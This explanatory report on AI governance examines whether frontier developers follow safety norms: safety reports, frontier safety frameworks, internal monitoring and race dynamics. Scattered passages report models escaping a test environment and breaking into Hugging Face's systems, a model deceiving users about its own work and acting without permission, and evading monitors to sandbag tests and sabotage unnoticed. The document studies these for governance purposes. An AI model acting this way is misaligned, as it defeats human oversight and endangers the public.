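# Establishing norms of careful development and deployment for advanced AI

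## What is a norm of careful AI development?

Norms of careful AI development are shared rules of conduct for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They cover how a company secures a model during training, which dangers it tests for, and what it tells the public on release. Few began as laws. A company that follows one does so largely because its leaders expect competitors to follow it too, and expect disapproval from staff, rivals or the press if they break it.

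The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX). Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The harms at issue can come from misuse, loss of control or accidents. In misuse, a person uses a model for a harmful purpose, such as making a weapon. In loss of control, a model acts in a way its developer did not authorize and cannot readily stop. An accident can happen without either, as when an AI agent with access to a firm's files misreads an instruction and deletes them.

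California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Possible causes include a model helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

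*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), says that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorisation, risks that were hypothetical until recently. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and reached the internet (Nolan and Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The law has only begun to address these risks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes companies' voluntary commitments as the governance that actually operates for the most capable systems. In September six US companies added another commitment by signing a safety accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord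 to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Whether such promises amount to norms therefore matters a great deal.

### Bicchieri's conditions

In everyday speech, "norm" can mean what people usually do or what they think they ought to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms in terms of both in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On this account, people follow a norm because they prefer to, and they have that preference only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think people ought to.

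The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, sets this out formally. Let R be a rule for situations of type S, and P a population. R is a norm in P if a large enough part of P, the "conditional followers", meet these conditions:

- They know that R exists and applies in S.
- They prefer to conform to R in S, provided that they believe (a) that enough of P conforms, and (b) that enough of P expects them to conform. Some people need a stronger version of (b), in which those who expect conformity also want it and may reward or punish.

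P *follows* the norm if enough of the conditional followers think the provisos hold. "Enough" has no fixed value, and each person may have a different threshold.

A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. For example, five developers might each be willing to delay a release for testing if the other four would, but be convinced that the others would not. All five are conditional followers, so the norm exists, but they all release without delay because they lack confidence in one another.

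Bicchieri considers situations in which interests conflict but everyone could still gain by cooperating. Her example is a prisoner's dilemma played once. If both players cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. A player who cares only about the money defects whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then exploiting a cooperator, and being exploited last. This player does best by doing what the other does. Two norm followers therefore face a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If "cooperate" means spending a month on safety tests and "defect" means skipping them, two norm-following developers may end up careful or careless depending on what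 each believes about the other, even if their values stay the same.

Bicchieri's definition describes people, and a company has no beliefs of its own. Applying the definition to a company means looking at the people who make its decisions (executives, directors, heads of safety) and the people whose opinions they care about, including researchers who could resign and join a rival.

### Habits, commitments, standards and laws

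A habit can look just like a norm from outside. Bicchieri gives the example of brushing one's teeth, which nearly everyone does, but not because others do. If a developer runs a certain test because its engineers find the results useful, it has a habit. It would keep running the test if every competitor stopped, and would drop it without embarrassment once the results stopped being useful.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise of conduct that no law or contract enforces. A company can make one quickly, but it starts to work as a norm only when others believe it or change their plans because of it. A technical standard is a written description of how to do something, such as measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so that results from different companies are comparable. The standard doesn't by itself require anyone to take the measurement. A law binds everyone it covers,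 whatever they expect of one another, and carries formal penalties. The penalties for breaking a norm are informal, and Bicchieri describes them as ranging from gossip to open censure to ostracism.

These forms can turn into one another. A habit becomes a norm when outsiders start to count on it and object when it is missing. A promise can speed that up, since people then know what to expect. A standard can make a vague norm precise enough for people to notice a breach, and a legislature can then write the rule into law.

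The practice of publishing a safety report with each new model has moved from custom to public commitment and, in some states, into law. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes the early steps. Leading laboratories typically released such reports, or "system cards", alongside their strongest models. In July 2023, several companies promised the Biden White House a report for every major public release that was more powerful than the existing state of the art. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group that this time included xAI committed to disclosing models' capabilities and being open about risk assessments. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, it requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified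 frontier model, and requires large frontier developers to also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar schemes.

Law has not fully replaced the norm, because SB 53 lets each company decide what its framework says. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini. How demanding those rules are still depends on what developers expect of one another.

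### Is the safety report a norm or a habit?

In Bicchieri's terms, the rule R is "publish a report on the model's capabilities, limits and dangers", the situation S is the release of a new frontier model, and the population P is the frontier developers. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 show that the companies knew the rule. They could also see other developers following it. In July 2025 Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as laboratories that customarily publish such reports, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. The remaining question is whether developers think they ought to publish, and whether they publish partly for that reason. Nobody can tell while everyone complies, so the informative cases are those in which a developer failed to publish.

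The way a company justifies not publishing a safety report can show that it recognizes a norm of publishing them. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* records that when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, a spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would not get one. People don't make excuses for dropping a mere habit, and arguing that one model is exempt implies that others are not. Bicchieri's theory predicts that people who want to escape a norm will often dispute which situation they are in, or avoid the situation where the norm applies. Her example is the Ik, a starving people of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied. The norm of repaying help still bound them, so they mended their roofs at night to keep neighbours from offering any. Such avoidance should worry anyone who relies on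 safety reports, because a company that decides for itself what counts as "frontier" can limit the rule to the occasions when it is convenient.

Criticism from peers is better evidence of a norm. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Barak also complained. Both worked for competitors of xAI and had something to gain from its embarrassment, but they appealed to a practice common to the industry, which suggests that a norm existed. The reply from Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, suggests the same. He said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though it gave no results, Nolan reports. He did not argue that a developer may release a model untested. xAI did not answer questions about the missing card and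 kept Grok 4 on sale. At the time, it faced no consequence beyond disapproval.

The hardest evidence to find is of a company giving something up to comply. When a company reports that its model is safe, it is close to advertising. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the top of its own scale, meaning the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. That finding is less comfortable to publish, but it is still ambiguous evidence, because customers can also read a frightening rating as a sign of how capable the product is. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not followed a framework it published in May. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control, but its reports on the models released since then contained no tiers. OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident it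 had complied with the law, and that a separate internal framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says that internal framework has no assessment for loss of control.

On balance, the evidence favours the existence of a norm, but a limited one. Developers expected one another to publish some kind of report, and by mid-2025 they were willing to say so publicly when a rival did not. There is much less evidence that they agreed on what the report must contain. Evidence from 2026 onwards is harder to interpret. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that publishes today may be doing so because its peers expect it or because the law requires it.

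### Development, testing and deployment

A developer publishes a report at release but can be careful or careless well before then, so it helps to separate three stages.

Development includes both training a model and using it inside the company before customers see it. Careful development means protecting the model's trained parameters from theft and supervising what it does inside the company. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say developers have often not applied safeguards internally. On paper, SB 53 requires a framework that covers the security of unreleased models and catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

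Testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, ideally before wide internal use as well as before release. Testing also carries risks. For example, the OpenAI models that reached the internet in July 2026 escaped from a test environment. Deployment covers the release and what follows, including who gets access and how fast, what the company discloses, and how it responds when something goes wrong.

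Outsiders can see some of these stages much better than others. Anyone can check whether a system card exists, but almost nobody outside a company can check how its staff used a model in the months before. This matters because people conform to a norm only if they believe others do, and when conduct is private they must infer that from visible results. *The Rules We Live By* discusses such norms, using premarital sex as an example. Many people can privately break a norm that is publicly endorsed, since those who comply only for fear of sanctions have nothing to fear in private. Bicchieri suggests that such norms may last longer than others because nobody observes the breaches, and may collapse quickly once people learn how common the breaches are. If that holds for AI companies, norms about internal use could look healthy until a single disclosure shows otherwise.

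### Stated, followed and tested norms

A norm is *stated* when companies have announced it, *followed* when their conduct usually matches the announcement, and *tested* when they have kept to it in a situation where breaking it would have benefited them. Each takes much more evidence to establish than the one before.

A company's statement of a rule is weak evidence that it will follow the rule. In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy, and soon afterwards it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in breach of the policy's terms, according to company documents that Drew describes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Google DeepMind does follow its rule on publishing safety information. Its *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026 and links to evaluation results in its safety reports, and in May 2026 the company issued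 the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*. But routine publication requires little sacrifice, and it doesn't show what the company would do if the results were bad and a competitor were about to launch.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release by October, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, not always telling users truthfully what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. On other measures it was the company's best model yet, so cancelling the release meant forgoing those improvements.

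How much the cancelled launch shows depends on OpenAI's motive. The company might have made the same decision for commercial reasons, since customers dislike a product that misreports its own work. It also expected its next models to be even more capable, so it was giving up one launch while keeping its competitive position. Even when one company's restraint is sincere, it is evidence of that company's own rule. It is evidence of a norm only if other developers expected the restraint and would feel bound to match it. Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case.

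Companies can also fail a test without breaking any promise, by withdrawing or weakening the promise once it becomes hard to keep. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported such a retreat in July. Detecting this requires comparing a company's current policy with the version in force before the promise became hard to keep, because the company's conduct can still match its current policy.

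## What do the norms ask a developer to do?

Developers have proposed or adopted careful practices for every stage of a model's life. Suppose a company is about to train a model, M, which it expects to be more capable than anything it has built before. If it followed all of these practices, it would:

1. Assess, before training, what harm M could do and which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards.
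2. Protect M's weights during training (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run a copy) and confine M to environments that it cannot easily leave.
3. Test M's behaviour before staff use it widely, and monitor it once they do.
4. Let outsiders test M before release, and then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.
5. Release M in steps, with a published report on its dangers.
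6. Watch for misuse and misbehaviour after release, report serious incidents, and restrict or withdraw M if necessary.

Some of these are routine at the largest companies, while others are still mainly proposals.

### How a frontier safety framework works

Developers usually take the first step by publishing a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy. Writing the rules early helps because a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

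A framework connects a threat to a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a decision. OpenAI went through the whole sequence with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. The threat was that an attacker, or the model acting without authorization, would break into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

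- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention; or
- devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on a benchmark in which models write attacks that exploit known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways to compromise both.

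OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitors that can halt a task, and limited access to the strongest cyber functions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released the model on 3 September.

### Three frameworks compared

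Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) have the same basic structure as OpenAI's, but they differ in which dangers they cover and what the developer has to establish.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misaligned AI and automated AI research |
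| Thresholds | One for each danger, with two for weapons | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
| What the developer must have | A "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely (recommended for the whole industry) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | A safety case, meaning a documented argument that the model is safe enough |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

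Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, which is more than a year older.

The companies do not agree on what is dangerous. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk when it updated its safety framework in 2025 (Fortune, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Anthropic's table of thresholds does not include cyberattacks, although OpenAI's most consequential safety decision of 2026 depended on its cyber threshold. A model could therefore trigger strict safeguards at one company and none at another.

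Anthropic's framework also separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

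Google DeepMind's framework gives the least detail on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed its tighter security standard but called the new governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, no model can be deployed broadly until an internal body approves its safety case.

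### One threshold in full

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is among the most detailed in any framework. The worry is that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if either of these conditions holds:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
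- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

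Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, giving an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would then need a scaleup of about 9 × 9 = 81. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if other sources of progress declined and AI tools made up the difference, keeping the overall pace constant. This applies even if progress without the tools would have been dramatically slower, because such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a rule meant to catch runaway acceleration, but a company in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research and would have to rely on its separate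 threshold for sabotage to deal with the danger. Anthropic says the line has been hard to define.

### Training and internal use

While M is in training, its developer has to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists controls that the company described in October 2024 as planned or already in place. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason, confirming on a hardware device and getting an employee's approval. Fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly "SL4", a level on a scale from the research institute RAND that is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic is less definite about its own plans, promising ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development.

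The developer also has to keep M contained. After OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and isolated risky work from the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI then expanded. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

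In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Whether care must cover internal use has been disputed. OpenAI's High threshold, which requires safeguards only before release, reflects an older view that the danger begins when outsiders get access. The case for that view is that a company knows its own staff, that they need to use a model to find its faults, and that publishing details of an unreleased model helps competitors. But a model used inside the company may be able to reach the code, weights and training of its own successor. Anthropic says that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by AI is probably greatest inside major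 AI companies. In an August 2026 report, it disclosed two unreleased successors to its Mythos 5 model, said that staff were using one of them heavily, and raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organization's systems from "very low" to "low" (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026).

The Hugging Face incident largely undermines the older view, since the harm came from the company's own testing and involved no customer. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation (a check on whether it behaves as intended) before staff use it, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). There is less agreement on what the public should learn about such models. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already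 analysed, but Anthropic itself makes that determination.

### Outside tests and the safety report

Before releasing M, a careful developer lets people with less to gain from the launch examine it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test Astra. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such testing compulsory for large models. Qualified third parties would test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government would have the power to block a release.

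Outside testers who see only the finished model learn little about how the company trained it or uses it internally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore also calls for embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

The safety report should tell readers what the tests found, including unwelcome results. For example, OpenAI's overview of Astra reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. However, Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* reports that at a summit in 2025, Udbhav Tiwari of the messaging company Signal said model documentation had become less detailed over several years, as developers grew more sensitive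 about disclosing limitations.

### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known early attempt at staged release was OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a model that continues text from a prompt. In February 2019 OpenAI released a small version with 124 million parameters and a paper on the model. It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about when researchers should publish.

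Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce its results. Others thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt, especially once newspapers called the model too dangerous to release. Some welcomed the attempt to think about misuse before publication, even if they doubted that GPT-2 needed it.

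OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave OpenAI nine months to look for problems, but after the replication it no longer kept the capability from anyone. The lack of observed misuse doesn't settle whether the caution was justified, because the most capable version was unavailable for most of that time.

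Developers still release models in steps, but the steps have changed. In 2019 OpenAI released weaker models first because it could not take back weights once it had published them. Today most leading developers run their models on their own servers and can widen or narrow access to a single model. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive work.

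### After release

Customers will use M in ways that no test anticipated, so monitoring has to continue. Wherever Astra can operate tools such as a browser, OpenAI uses the same kind of monitoring for customers as it does internally. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the model continues.

Incident reports let other developers learn from a failure. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected or concerning behavior by its models, along with six reports from the previous six months. A developer's own safeguards can also fail. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

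Withdrawing a model is the last resort, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can do it quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the updated model flattered users excessively and endorsed bad ideas.

### Can publishing the weights be careful?

A developer that publishes M's weights (its trained parameters) gives up most of these later steps. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, including by retraining it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies or recall them. On a strict view, an irreversible release is never careful. Defenders of open-weight models reply that publication lets independent researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

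Both sides can accept that publishing a weak model is harmless, so they disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish and how to test for that. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that the retrained model still fell short of the High threshold. This is the right kind of test because it measures what the model could do in an attacker's hands. But the developer's judgment has to be right the first time, even for retraining methods that nobody has invented yet.

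### How safe is safe enough?

Engineers in some older industries have numerical safety targets. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable target, because they have little experience of the failures they most fear and each new model may fail differently from the last.

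Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. It says that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because in general it does not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI's openness about Astra, but pointed out that OpenAI defines the scale and its "Critical" threshold, and also makes the assessment.

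Developers and their critics also disagree about whether to judge M by its absolute risk or only by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the danger from models that already exist. If the yearly chance of a major attack is 2% and M raises it to 2.1%, the increase seems minor, but ten developers who each reasoned this way could together raise it to 3%. Anthropic permits arguments from marginal risk, but it must acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant, and its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision in which marginal risk plays a major role. These conditions make the reasoning visible but don't limit how high the risk can go.

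### What does caution cost?

Some people think careful development does more harm than good. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to preventable deaths, which he compared to murder. The argument deserves to be taken seriously. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a month of extra testing delayed that benefit by a month, 500,000 more people would die. Those deaths are easy to ignore because nobody would know who the people were.

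Smaller drawbacks are already visible. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by organizations trying to fix their own security flaws. OpenAI's monitors may also interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

One reply is that delaying a model by a month rarely delays a cure by as much. Existing models remain available in the meantime, and Amodei says a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He moved from biology to AI hoping to speed up medicine, and he wants both faster drug approval and stricter testing of AI models.

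The other reply is that delay may prevent a much larger loss. In the example above, 500,000 people die because of the month's delay. In a world of 8 billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 1 in 16,000. Whether people find that threshold low depends on how serious they think the risk of extinction from advanced AI is. The calculation supports a delay only if it reduces the risk. If the company spends the month on tests that could not change its decision, or a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the 500,000 people still die and the risk hardly falls.

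### What can an outsider check?

Some commitments are precise enough for outsiders to check. Others contain exact numbers that only insiders can verify, or use terms that each company interprets for itself.

| Practice | What the developer has said | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reports | Anthropic will publish one every 3 to 6 months | Yes, from the dates |
| Outside review of risk reports | Anthropic's reviewers may have no financial interest in the company | Largely, if reviewers disclose their interests |
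| Internal openness | Anthropic will show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees | Only if employees speak up |
| Response to alarms | OpenAI staff have 30 minutes to rule out a serious breach | Only with access to internal records |
| Incident reports | OpenAI will disclose notable misbehaviour by its models | What it reports, but not what it leaves out |
| Adequate safeguards | OpenAI's must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | No, without an agreed measure |
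| Proof of safety | Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" | No, without an agreed standard of proof |

Even a dated goal can depend on the developer's own judgment. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to match or outperform the outsiders it pays to find ways around its bioweapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026. Anyone can check that date against the deadline, but Anthropic itself compared its performance with the outsiders'.

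Precise rules make small failures visible, which gives companies a reason to avoid such rules. Anthropic's first framework required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well have been true, but a vaguer rule, such as a requirement to provide a "strong argument", would not have revealed such a small lapse.

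## Why is one careful company not enough?

A developer that followed every practice described so far would spend time and computing power that a less careful rival could put into its next model. If the rival then built the first dangerous system, the careful developer's restraint would not have protected anyone. Economists and philosophers have modelled when this happens and how much a single company can do about it.

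### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first and wins.
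4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team also raises the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams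 make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, and so loses less by lowering its safety.

The formulas give these disaster risks when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

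Surprisingly, knowledge about capabilities raises the risk, because the leader in a close race has to give up most of its precautions to be sure of winning. Say the leader has capability 0.8, its only rival has 0.6, enmity is 1, and both know these numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.3, and the rival could beat it by dropping its own safety to 0.29. To be sure of winning, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, and it then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

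Extra teams can, however, make the race safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

The same set-up can be used to calculate what one careful team can achieve, although Armstrong and colleagues do not work out this case. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ and *e* are both 1, the risk starts at 50%. One team then switches to complete safety. If the other doesn't notice, it carries on as before and usually wins, so the risk falls only to 44%. If it knows about the switch and believes it, its best response is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, since it no longer has to hurry, and the risk falls to about 12%. With five teams, however, the other four still have to compete with one another. Even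 if they all believe the careful team, the risk falls only from 80% to about 75%.

### Doubtful assumptions

The model assumes that the race has an endpoint and that the first company to reach it wins a very large prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call the case for a definite endpoint speculative. Companies may instead have to keep racing to stay ahead, and in many markets latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If moving first brings less advantage, companies have less reason to skimp on safety.

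The model is also too pessimistic in treating safety purely as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample, since an AI that misreports its own work is both less safe and harder to sell. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, while several companies were still competing.

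The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so it is not an argument for keeping precautions secret. The careful team in the example above did the most good when its rival knew about its precautions. Even for capabilities, models differ on whether secrecy helps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

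### Care as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, describe responsible development as a possible collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that do this can still compete over everything else.

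Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. Those pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it harms may never have bought it. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the company could pay.

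The paper lists five factors that make cooperation likelier:

- *High trust*: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: everyone does well if all cooperate.
- *Low exposure*: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- *Shared downside*: everyone does badly if nobody cooperates.

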